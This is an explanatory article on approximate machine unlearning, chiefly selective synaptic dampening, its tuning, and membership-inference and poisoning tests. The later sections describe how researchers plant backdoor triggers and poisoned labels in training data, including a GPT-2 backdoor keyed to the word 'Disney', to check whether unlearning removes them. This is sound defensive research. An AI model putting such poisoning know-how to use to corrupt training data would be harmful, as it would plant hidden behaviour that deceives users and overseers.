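# Approximate unlearning by dampening, pruning and editing weights, and what stronger tests find

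## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and interest grew with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. A developer can always discard the model and train a new one without the data, but for large models this costs too much to do on request. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to change the existing model, but they disagree about how to tell whether such a change removes the data or merely hides it.

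### How training data shapes a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training sets their values. A training program starts from random weights, draws an example from the dataset, runs it through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right answer. It then works out the gradient of the loss: for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

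new weight = old weight − η × (gradient of the loss for that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant. In practice the program averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples and goes through the dataset many times.

Suppose a patient's record enters training at the tenth step and shifts the weights a little. The program computes the eleventh gradient at the shifted weights, so the eleventh step and every later one differ from what they would have been without the record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence of each step on earlier ones among the main obstacles to unlearning, along with the randomness of the batches. Subtracting the record's own gradients at the end would not help much, because the record's effect on the later steps would remain.

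Deleting the record from the company's database doesn't change the model. The weights are stored in a separate file, and no part of that file corresponds to one patient. In *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) divide a deletion into two steps. The company first erases the data from the stored dataset, which it can do with a delete command, and then removes the data's contribution from the trained model, for which no such command exists.

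### Memorisation

Much of what a model learns from an example is general. One cat photograph among thousands helps a classifier recognise cats, but a different photograph would have helped as much. The rest is memorisation, which is information in the weights about particular training examples, whether or not the model repeats it when prompted.

For classifiers there is a precise measure, due to Feldman (2020), which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain with a mislabelled picture. Take an image of a cat that carries the label "chair". Train many models with the image in the dataset and many without it. The memorisation score is the difference between two probabilities:

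score = P(model answers "chair" | image in training) − P(model answers "chair" | image left out)

If 95 in 100 models answer "chair" when trained on the image, and 1 in 100 does when trained without it, the score is 0.94. A typical, correctly labelled cat image scores close to zero because models classify it correctly whether or not they trained on it, while rare and mislabelled examples score highest.

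Researchers often test language models for verbatim repetition by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continues with the rest word for word. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses this test. Models can repeat passages without overfitting, and they memorise some text even when developers have removed most duplicates. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that such repetition increases with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the data, and prompt length. Deletion is therefore harder to check, because a passage that does not appear after a short prompt may appear after a longer one.

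A model can also hold only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 675 megabytes for the largest model. Memorisation rose with the amount of data until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to generalise.

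### Why people ask for removal

The original motive for removing data from trained models was privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds. The Spanish tax agency's *Right of deletion* lists these grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis for using it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal obligations.

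It is less clear whether Article 17 applies to a model trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, describes the question as still under debate, though machine learning researchers often assume that the article does apply. The EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, considered related questions at the Irish regulator's request, including when a model counts as anonymous. If a regulator finds that a developer broke the law in building a model, it may order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or to retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

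Copyright is another reason to remove data. A rights holder may object to the use of a work in training, or to outputs that resemble it too closely, and these complaints call for different remedies. Wang and colleagues mention that developers may also want to remove records that are outdated, incorrect, or poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted them to make the model misbehave.

### The model that never saw the data

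All these requests divide the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and serves as the reference for successful unlearning.

Training involves chance, so retraining twice on the same data yields two different sets of weights. The reference is therefore a distribution of possible models. Comparing weights one by one is not very informative, because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

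The retrained model may still get some of the forget set right. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. The retrained model still recognises the two removed circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. An unlearning procedure that made the model fail on the circles too might look thorough, but its result would not match the retrained model.

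### Exact, certified and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning is any procedure that produces the retrained model, or a model drawn from the same distribution. Full retraining qualifies trivially. The best-known method that takes less computation is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced.

The developer splits the training data into shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard alone. The developer also divides each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. To answer a query, the developer combines the models' predictions by vote. Only one model has used any given record, so to delete a record, the developer can retrain that model without it, starting from the weights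 saved just before its slice was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand classes, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of images whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each class. Starting from a model pretrained on public data reduces such losses considerably, but the guarantee then does not cover the public data.

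The savings also wear off as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random on S shards and the developer handles them together, the expected share of the data to retrain on, leaving slices aside, is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, 20 requests affect 64% and 60 requests affect 95%. This is consistent with what Bourtoule and colleagues found, that the speed-up disappears at around three requests per shard. The saved weights take up storage, and the developer must adopt the scheme before training begins, so it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. Hayes and colleagues add that training and running a collection of the largest models could be prohibitively expensive.

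A more recent exact method, described in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), fits a simple classifier on fixed features using a formula instead of gradient training. The data enters the formula only through sums, so the method deletes a record by subtracting its contribution and rechecking the few later choices that the subtraction might change. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining every time, up to rounding error. With hand-designed features, the classifier reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee does not cover that network's own training data.

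Certified unlearning is a weaker standard than equality with a model built without the forget set. It requires a proved bound, usually written with the parameter epsilon, on how well anyone can tell the two models apart. Methods typically obtain the bound by adding random noise to the weights. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that most of the proofs assume a loss with a simple bowl shape, which deep networks do not have. Only a handful of recent methods avoid that assumption.

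Approximate unlearning, in the narrow sense, changes a trained model with the aim of matching one retrained without the removed data. It takes less computation than retraining but has no proved guarantee. It is also called "inexact" or "heuristic" unlearning. Some surveys, such as *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), use "approximate" more broadly to include certified methods. Without a proof, the only evidence that a method works comes from tests.

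### Guessing who was in the training data

The most common test is membership inference, in which a tester uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident on data they were trained on. For example, a classifier might give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 99% for scans from its training set and about 85% for new scans. Someone who has a patient's scan could run it through the model and guess that it was in the training set if that probability exceeds 95%. If the training set consisted of cancer patients' scans, a correct guess of membership would reveal that the patient had cancer.

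Hayes and colleagues describe a test of unlearning as a game in which a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives an example that the model has supposedly unlearned or one that was never in the data, and the attacker must guess which. If unlearning has produced the same distribution of models as retraining, no attacker can do better than chance. An attacker's failure to beat chance doesn't prove that the distributions match, because the attacker may simply be poor. Using a single cut-off of 95% for every example is crude, because some images are easy for any model and others are hard. Stronger attacks fit a separate rule to each example.

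### Three goals under one name

People who want a model to "forget" data may mean that it should no longer repeat the data, that it should resemble a model retrained without the data, or that nobody should be able to recover the data from its weights. A method can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others.

Stopping a model from repeating the data is the easiest goal. A filter on the outputs achieves it, and so does training the model to refuse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an extreme case in which removing a classifier's output unit for one class reduces its accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such methods "unlearning" and would keep the word for attempts to match the retrained model. They have a good argument at least about measurement. On many benchmarks, a model scores higher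 for failing to give the reference answer, so a blanket refusal earns a top score even where the retrained model would have answered partly correctly.

A model that resembles the retrained one can still produce the content that someone wanted removed. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of the personal photographs in the training set show the character. A film studio would therefore gain little from knowing that a model behaves as if it had never trained on the studio's images. For a person who has withdrawn consent, that may be exactly what matters, and a filter on the outputs may be irrelevant. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also proves that a model can match the retrained one in all its outputs on a dataset and still differ from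 it internally.

Whether deleted data can be recovered depends on what the attacker has. Someone with the weights can read the hidden layers or train the model further, but a user typing prompts can do neither. Even exact unlearning does not protect against an attacker who kept a copy of the old model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues attacked their exactly unlearned classifiers, they learned nothing about the deleted records from the new model alone. When they compared it with the old model, they could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that stayed, so guessing would score 0.5. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a later deletion can therefore help expose the people who requested it.

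### Three ways of changing the weights

Three families of approximate methods change the weights directly. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. Weight pruning sets chosen weights to zero or removes whole units of the network. Targeted model editing changes a small group of weights so that the model stops producing a particular fact or string.

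Dampening, pruning and editing all assume that the influence of the data to be removed sits in a small set of weights that someone can find. Gradient training does not guarantee this locality, because each example can change any weight in the network and every later step builds on the result.

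## Selective synaptic dampening step by step

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights most specialised to the forget set, without further training. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for Fisher forgetting, an older method that adds random noise to every weight in the network.

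### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, began with an idealised case. If the loss were an exact quadratic bowl, one calculated step would carry the weights from the lowest point for all the data to the lowest point for the retain set alone:

new weights = old weights − B⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the retain set)

Here B is a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries, so Golatkar and colleagues approximated it with a single number per weight. That approximation proved too crude for the step itself. They therefore left the step out and kept only the noise, whose original purpose was to cover the step's errors:

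new weight = old weight + c × F^(−1/4) × (a random number from a normal distribution)

F measures how much the retain set depends on the weight, and c sets the overall amount of noise. A weight that matters 10,000 times less to the retain set receives ten times as much noise. The noise should obscure what the weights encode about the forget set while doing little harm to the rest. But the formula doesn't move the weights towards those of the retrained model, so the method works only if the two sets of weights are already close.

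This worked fairly well in the original experiments. Golatkar and colleagues took networks that classified every training image correctly and removed the influence of 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class. The networks then misclassified 23.3% of those images, compared with 19.3% for networks retrained without them. Their error on the retain set rose from zero to 8%.

Foster and colleagues got much worse results with Fisher forgetting on ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. When they removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy on the other classes fell to 1.18%, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. Golatkar and colleagues had used a small network, pretrained on similar images and then briefly trained on the target data, which helps keep the original and retrained weights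 close. Fisher forgetting also took eight hours, while retraining took half an hour and SSD two minutes. A method that takes 16 times as long as retraining has little practical use. Foster and colleagues blamed the lost accuracy on adding noise to every weight, and decided to leave most of them unchanged.

### Fisher importance

To choose which weights to change, SSD uses Fisher importance, the average squared gradient for one weight over a dataset:

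F = average over the examples of (gradient of the loss for this weight)²

The method has to square the gradients before averaging them. Suppose one image has a gradient of +2 for some weight and another has −2. The gradients cancel when averaged, even though the loss on both images depends on the weight. The average of their squares is 4, which reflects that dependence.

The published SSD program gets this order partly wrong. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that it averages the gradients within each batch and then squares the average. If the two images above fall into the same batch, the program records an importance of zero. The values also depend on how the program shuffles the images into batches, so SSD, which Foster and colleagues describe as deterministic, gives slightly different results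 from run to run.

The error probably affects some forget sets more than others. Images of one class tend to pull a weight in the same direction, so their gradients cancel less when averaged than those of a mixed batch. This would make the weights look more specialised to a class than they are. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the calculation but kept the old settings, without searching for new ones to suit the corrected values. Accuracy on the remaining classes became steadier, but accuracy on the forgotten class began to vary widely with the random seed used in training.

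### The dampening rule

The simplest way to use these importances would be to set every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero. Nearly every weight has some, so this would ruin the model. Foster and colleagues instead compare two importances for each weight, F_forget over the forget set and F_all over the whole training set. They select the weight if

F_forget > α × F_all

and then multiply it by

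min(λ × F_all / F_forget, 1)

The threshold α (alpha) sets how specialised a weight must be before the method changes it. The constant λ (lambda) controls how much the method shrinks it, and the cap at 1 prevents any weight from growing.

Suppose three weights are each 0.8, with α = 10 and λ = 1, the settings that Foster and colleagues used for ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets. The first weight is 5 times as important to the forget set as to the whole training set. This ratio is below the threshold α, so the weight stays at 0.8. The second weight has a ratio of 25, so the method multiplies it by 1/25, or 0.04, which leaves 0.032. The third has a ratio of 800, so the method multiplies it by 0.00125, which leaves 0.001.

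A ratio as high as 800 can occur only when the forget set is very small. The whole training set includes the forget set, so if the forget set makes up a fraction q of the data, F_all is at least q × F_forget and the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. For one class out of 100 equal classes the limit is 100. A weight that matters to that class and to nothing else would therefore keep 1% of its size. For a forget set of a tenth of the data or more, no weight can pass a threshold of 10, and the method does nothing at all. (The limit holds for importances calculated correctly, and the batch averaging in the published program can break it.)

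Foster and colleagues prefer shrinking to pruning because pruning treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far beyond it. With their settings, however, shrinking differs little from pruning. A weight just over the threshold keeps a fraction λ/α of its size, and every other selected weight keeps less.

| Network and task | α | λ | Most that a selected weight can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
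| ResNet18, all CIFAR tasks | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Vision Transformer, whole class | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Vision Transformer, part of a class | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| ResNet18, one person's face | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

On ResNet18, then, every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size on the CIFAR tasks and shrinks almost to zero on the face task. This is close to pruning, but there is one piece of evidence that the remainder matters. In *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) searched over settings for the rocket class and found that λ made little difference except at exactly zero, where accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest that a weight of zero can act like a dead neuron. They tried this on only one class and one network, so it is weak evidence for a general difference between dampening and pruning.

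### Stored importances and cost

F_all is computed over the whole training set, so the developer can calculate it once, after training, and store it. Strictly, it should cover only the retain set, but that set changes with every deletion request, and the developer would have to go through nearly all the data again each time. The two versions are almost the same as long as the forget set is small.

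The stored file holds one number per weight. Once it exists, the developer can discard the training data. *FiCABU* (2025), which describes a processor that runs a version of SSD on small devices, presents this as an advantage because such devices have little room for a training set. The developer still needs the forget set to compute F_forget, so someone must keep or resubmit a record to have its influence removed.

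SSD takes little computation. Calculating F_all takes one pass through the training data, and each request then takes one pass through the forget set and one through the weights. Storing F_all in advance saved about 84% of SSD's own computing time. On ResNet18, the whole procedure took about 120 seconds, including loading the model and measuring the results, compared with 308 to 1,805 seconds for retraining. On a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with 85 million weights, it took about 656 seconds.

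After many requests, the stored importances no longer match the current model. Foster and colleagues expect this to do little harm. At worst, they foresee the method protecting weights it has already shrunk. They are more concerned about accumulated damage. SSD has no repair step, and each request removes a little more of the network, so accuracy on the retain set must eventually start to fall.

### Choosing alpha and lambda

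Foster and colleagues chose their settings with 50 runs of an automated search on two classes, then applied them to the other classes, where they sometimes worked badly. With α = 10, removing the class "baby" from ResNet18 cut accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes from 76% to 44%. On the Vision Transformer, the threshold could be too high instead. After SSD was used to remove the class "lamp", the model still classified 37% of lamps correctly.

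Schoepf and colleagues describe a range of α in which the method works. Lower values damage the model, and higher values cause too little forgetting. The range was about 10 to 80 for forgetting rockets in CIFAR-100, where they are their own class. It was about 5 to 25 in CIFAR-20, which has the same images under 20 broader labels and groups rockets with other vehicles. So the right α depends on which other images share the label, even when the images to forget are identical.

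A developer could find the range by trying several values of α and comparing each result with a retrained model, but anyone who had a retrained model would not need SSD. Without one, a drop in accuracy on the retain set suggests that α is too low, but accuracy can't show that α is too high, because a model that has barely changed keeps its accuracy.

### Examples that the model has learned perfectly

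Fisher importance depends on the squared gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the model learns an example. For the usual classification loss, the gradient at the output for the correct label is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The gradients of all the weights depend on this error. The squared error is 0.01 when p is 0.9, 0.0001 when p is 0.99, and one hundred-millionth when p is 0.9999. An image that the model has memorized could therefore add almost nothing to F_forget.

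Fisher importance in the strict sense suffers less from this. Golatkar and colleagues compute it with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, whereas SSD uses the recorded label. Unlikely labels, which have large gradients, then count in proportion to their probability. For a model with two classes, this gives p(1 − p) instead of SSD's (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, that is about 0.01, which is 99 times SSD's value.

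Researchers disagree about whether small gradients mean little memorisation. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the strength of memorisation as how far the weights would have to move after an example is removed, and argues that, to a first approximation, it rises with the size of the gradient. On that view, SSD is right to treat large gradients as a sign of memorisation. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) likewise uses squared gradients to measure how much information a model holds about data. Feldman's memorisation score supports the opposite view. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) notes that this score tends to be highest for unusual and mislabelled examples. A network trained until it labels a picture of a cat "chair" with near certainty has memorised that picture thoroughly, yet the picture's gradient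 is close to zero.

SSD depends on the ratio of the two importances, so small gradients alone don't make it fail. Suppose the network gives the mislabelled cat's label a probability of 0.999 and gives ordinary images' labels 0.99999. The cat's squared error is then 10,000 times that of an ordinary image, and SSD should be able to pick out the weights behind it. Now suppose that training stopped earlier and the ordinary images average a squared error of 0.01. The cat's squared error, still 0.000001, is 10,000 times smaller than that average, and SSD would probably leave its weights alone. A few images that the model still gets wrong are enough to raise the average this far, because large errors dominate an average of squares.

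The gradient also describes only very small changes to a weight, whereas SSD makes large ones. If the loss is flat around a weight's current value, its gradient is nearly zero, but shrinking the weight by 90% may still make the model lose the memorised answer. The original experiments do not show how often this matters, because Foster and colleagues chose their forget sets by class or at random rather than by how strongly the model had memorised the images. Mislabelled and poisoned data provide a more direct test.

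### Variants without labels or tuning

In Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, a second version of the method replaces the loss with the size of the model's output. For each weight it calculates

importance = average over the examples of |gradient of (the sum of the squared outputs)|

and puts this into the same dampening rule. The purpose was to do without labels, for example when a company holds a catalogue of copyrighted pictures and wants to remove any influence they may have had. The change may also help with examples that the model has learned perfectly. If the outputs are raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities, their size can still respond to a weight when the loss has reached zero.

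The loss-free version completely removed the lamp class from the Vision Transformer, whereas SSD had left 37% accuracy on that class. It is no less sensitive to the threshold, α. When removing the rocket class from ResNet18, α = 1 reduced accuracy on the other classes to 17%. Values from 5 to 25 removed the rocket class and kept accuracy on the others between 75% and 76%. At α = 50, the model still recognised 72% of rockets.

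Schoepf and colleagues tried to remove the need for tuning. Their adaptive version fixes λ at 1 and decides in advance what share of the weights to select:

percentage of weights selected = log(1 + 100 × size of forget set / size of training set)

It then sets α to the ratio that selects that share. With natural logarithms, a forget set of 1% of the data selects 0.7% of the weights, and one of 5% selects 1.8%. The share grows more slowly than the forget set, on the assumption that similar images depend on some of the same weights.

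This repaired the worst failures. Accuracy on the remaining classes stayed at 76% after "baby" was removed, and the Vision Transformer no longer recognised lamps. But the formula uses only the size of the forget set, so it can't account for how many of those examples the model should still classify correctly. When Schoepf and colleagues removed babies from CIFAR-20, where they belong to the broader class "people", a retrained ResNet18 still classified 80% of them correctly. After adaptive dampening, accuracy on them was zero, a case of over-forgetting.

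### Dampening in language models

*FALCON* (2025) and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) apply SSD to language models as a baseline. Both replace the classification loss with log-perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text, and keep the rest of the method the same.

The threshold and dampening constant had to be tuned again. *FALCON* tried thresholds from 0.1 to 5 and constants from 0.0001 to 1, and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* tried constants as low as 0.00001. If these constants play the role of λ, much of that range amounts to pruning. With a threshold of 5 and a constant of 0.0001, for example, a selected weight would keep at most 0.002% of its size.

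Both papers also have a different aim from the image experiments. They use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a method does well if the model can no longer answer them. This tests whether a topic has become harder to get out of the model, not whether the model resembles one that never trained on particular documents.

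### The original tests

Foster and colleagues measured accuracy on the forget and retain sets and ran a membership inference attack. The attack uses the spread of the model's predicted probabilities for an image to decide whether the image was in the training data, applying the same rule to all images. Its score is the percentage of forget-set images it labels as training data. Foster and colleagues regard unlearning as good if this score matches a retrained model's score, which may be above zero.

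| Forget set | Network | Untouched | Retrained | Dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, a class in CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 93.40% | 1.04% | 2.20% |
| Vegetables, a class in CIFAR-20 | ResNet18 | 89.52% | 9.74% | 16.96% |
| Sea, part of a class in CIFAR-20 | ResNet18 | 90.80% | 52.09% | 21.80% |
| Sea, part of a class in CIFAR-20 | Vision Transformer | 88.40% | 65.96% | 82.20% |
| 100 random images from CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 75.78% | 74.22% | 72.65% |
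| 100 random images from CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 90.76% | 91.77% | 85.54% |

SSD's most impressive result is on the rocket class, where it changed 1.7% of the weights, or roughly 190,000. Accuracy on rockets fell from 81% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained model's 72.8%. The attack's score came within about one percentage point of the retrained model's. These results are good evidence that changing a small group of weights is enough to stop a network from naming a class, but weaker evidence that the images have left no trace, since deleting the class's output unit would lower accuracy on rockets just as far.

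A low attack score doesn't reliably show even that a model has forgotten the class. The dampened Vision Transformer still recognised 37% of lamps, but the attack scored 0.40% on it, against 2.27% on the retrained model. For electrical devices, a broader class, the dampened model still recognised 54%, and the attack scored 1.32%, again lower than on the retrained model.

SSD's results are mixed when the retrained model should still recognise most of the forget set. For images of the sea, which share a label with other natural scenes, SSD made ResNet18 forget too much and the Vision Transformer hardly enough.

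The random images matter most for privacy because deletion requests come from individuals, not whole classes. On ResNet18, the dampened model's attack score is 1.57 points from the retrained model's, and Foster and colleagues describe the two as similar. But the untouched model's score is 1.56 points away, so by that standard doing nothing would have been just as good. The gap amounts to one or two images in a hundred, and when Schoepf and colleagues repeated the test with the adaptive version, its score varied by about four points between runs. On the Vision Transformer, the retrained model scores higher than the untouched one, which means the attack labels slightly more of the images as training data when the model never trained on them than when it did.

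The attack labels about three quarters of the 100 images as training data whether or not the model trained on them, because the model is confident about them either way. CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of each class, and a random one is usually typical. ResNet18 classified 95.3% of the 100 images correctly when it had trained on them and 94.1% when it had not. Since the attack gives both models nearly the same score, a similar score for the dampened model can't be used to tell which of the two it resembles.

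Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, built a test in which the two are easy to tell apart. They trained a small network on every pairing of a set of colours with a set of shapes, each appearing once, so that it learned to produce all pairs equally often. A network retrained without the red circle almost never produces one. With 256 pairs and 1,020 samples from the network per trial, their detector detected the deletion in 99.9% of trials after retraining and raised a false alarm in 1.84% of trials on the untouched network.

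After SSD with α = 10 and λ = 1, the figure was 1.83%. With 64 and 16 pairs, SSD was also indistinguishable from leaving the network alone. Another approximate method, which lowers the probability of the unwanted pair while training on the others, passed the test for 98% of pairs when there were 16, but did far worse with 256.

The threshold may explain part of SSD's failure. With 16 records and α = 10, the method selects a weight only if a single record accounts for more than 62.5% of its total importance. Every colour and shape also occurs in other records, so few weights are likely to qualify. With 256 records, the required share falls to 3.9%, and the threshold alone is a less convincing explanation. Luo and colleagues used only one pair of settings, and a lower α might have removed more. But those settings had worked for whole classes on ResNet18, and for single records they removed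 nothing that the test could detect.

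## Dampening tested on poisoned and mislabelled data

Forgetting random training images is a poor test of dampening because a network classifies most of them the same way whether or not it trained on them. Researchers can make training data's effect much larger by deliberately corrupting some of it. They then know in advance how the corruption should change the network's behaviour, and can measure directly whether dampening removes that change.

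One way to do this is to plant a backdoor. The researcher adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives those images the same false label. The network learns to assign that label to any image with the trigger, while classifying other images normally. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made networks give the false label to 100% of images with the trigger. Networks trained without the poisoned images gave it to almost none.

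Yoon and colleagues consider poison tests particularly informative because they check whether the data still influences a model's behaviour, not just whether the model avoids repeating it.

Another kind of corruption swaps labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs, so that the network confuses them. The swap can also happen by accident, for example when annotators misread their instructions.

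### Backdoors and confused classes

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues considered a developer who learns after training that some of the data is bad but can identify only part of it. For the backdoor test, they took 500 images, or 1% of the training data, and turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, which is about three pixels in a CIFAR image. For the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and of half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100.

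They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images as the forget set. They measured success by testing the network on new images, either with the trigger or from the two confused classes, and counting how many it classified correctly.

In this setting the retrained model is not a good reference, because the retain set still contains the bad data that nobody has found. Retraining did not remove the backdoor even when the developer had found 80% of the poisoned images, because the remaining 100 were enough for the network to learn the trigger again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects retraining as the standard when some of the bad data is unknown.

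SSD removed the backdoor using only 10% of the poisoned images, the best result of any method compared. It also worked on PCam, a set of lymph node scans, using a small share of the poisoned images. But it lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods left it almost unchanged.

SSD probably needs so few examples because Fisher importance is an average. All the poisoned images have the same trigger and the same false label, so 50 of them should point to roughly the same weights as 500 would.

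SSD removed more than retraining without the 50 known images would have. The retrained model still has the backdoor because the other 450 poisoned images remain in its training data, whereas SSD removed their influence too. A developer wants this after an attack, but it would count as over-forgetting if the request had been to delete 50 particular records and keep the rest.

SSD did not improve on the untouched network in the confusion test. It also lowered average accuracy on the other classes by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100.

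### What the importance ratios show

Goel and colleagues suspected that the backdoor depends on a few weights, while the confusion is spread over many. To check, they looked at the ratio of importances that SSD uses to select weights. A few weights in the backdoored network had ratios of around 800, while no ratio in the confused network reached 200.

On this account, the locality assumption holds for some training data but not all. A trigger is a feature that appears nowhere else in the dataset, so the network can handle it with a few weights that do little else. But to tell cats from dogs, the network has to use features such as fur and ears, which also help it recognise other animals.

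The ratios are not conclusive, however. A ratio of 150 is far above the threshold of 10 that Foster and colleagues used for ResNet18, so SSD may well have shrunk weights in the confused network. The lost accuracy on other classes suggests that it did, without undoing the confusion.

The confusion test would also be hard for SSD no matter where the relevant weights were. Once half the labels are wrong, a picture of a cat is as likely to be labelled "dog" as "cat", so the network can't learn the difference from the labels. Retraining on the correctly labelled half can fix this, but SSD has no training step. A backdoored network already recognises the objects in its images and only has to stop responding to the trigger. SSD's failure on confused classes is therefore weaker evidence against locality than it first appears.

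### Potion

SSD caused large losses of accuracy on backdoors partly because its settings are hard to choose. The developer doesn't know how much poison there is in total, and can't use the rest of the data as a clean reference because it contains poison too. The adaptive version of SSD, for example, sets the share of weights to change from the size of the forget set, so it would select about 0.7% of the weights if the developer had found all 500 poisoned images, but only 0.1% if they had found 50.

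Potion, a 2024 extension of SSD, uses the known poisoned images to decide when to stop dampening. It dampens a few weights, measures how often the network still gives those images their false label, and repeats until that rate falls below a preset level. The exact level matters little, because the backdoor tends to disappear suddenly. Ordinary deletion requests provide no such signal, because a network should often still classify the deleted images correctly.

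In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 2% of the data poisoned, Potion healed 93.7% of the poison, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining without the known poisoned examples. Potion reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

Those tests used at most 2% poison, and Potion can severely reduce a model's accuracy when there is more. Mozafari and colleagues applied it to a large pretrained image network, using new images containing the trigger instead of the original poisoned ones. It removed the backdoor almost completely every time. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, accuracy stayed at 98.4%, but with 10% poisoned it fell to 10.5%, about the level of guessing. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 87.8% with 2% poison and 49.4% with 20%.

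### Poison without a shared trigger

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) made the task easier in one respect by including all of the poison in the forget set, so retraining without that set would completely remove the poison's influence. They allowed each unlearning method up to 10% of the computation of the original training. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

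SSD was one of the eight, but they did not try it on every kind:

| Poison | What it does | Network | SSD included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adds random noise to each chosen example, with little effect on accuracy | ResNet-18 and GPT-2 | On ResNet-18 only |
| Targeted | Alters training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image | ResNet-18 | Yes |
| Backdoor | Makes the word "Disney" in a film review trigger a chosen answer | GPT-2 | No |
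| Indiscriminate | Alters training images to lower accuracy on all test images | ResNet-18 | No |

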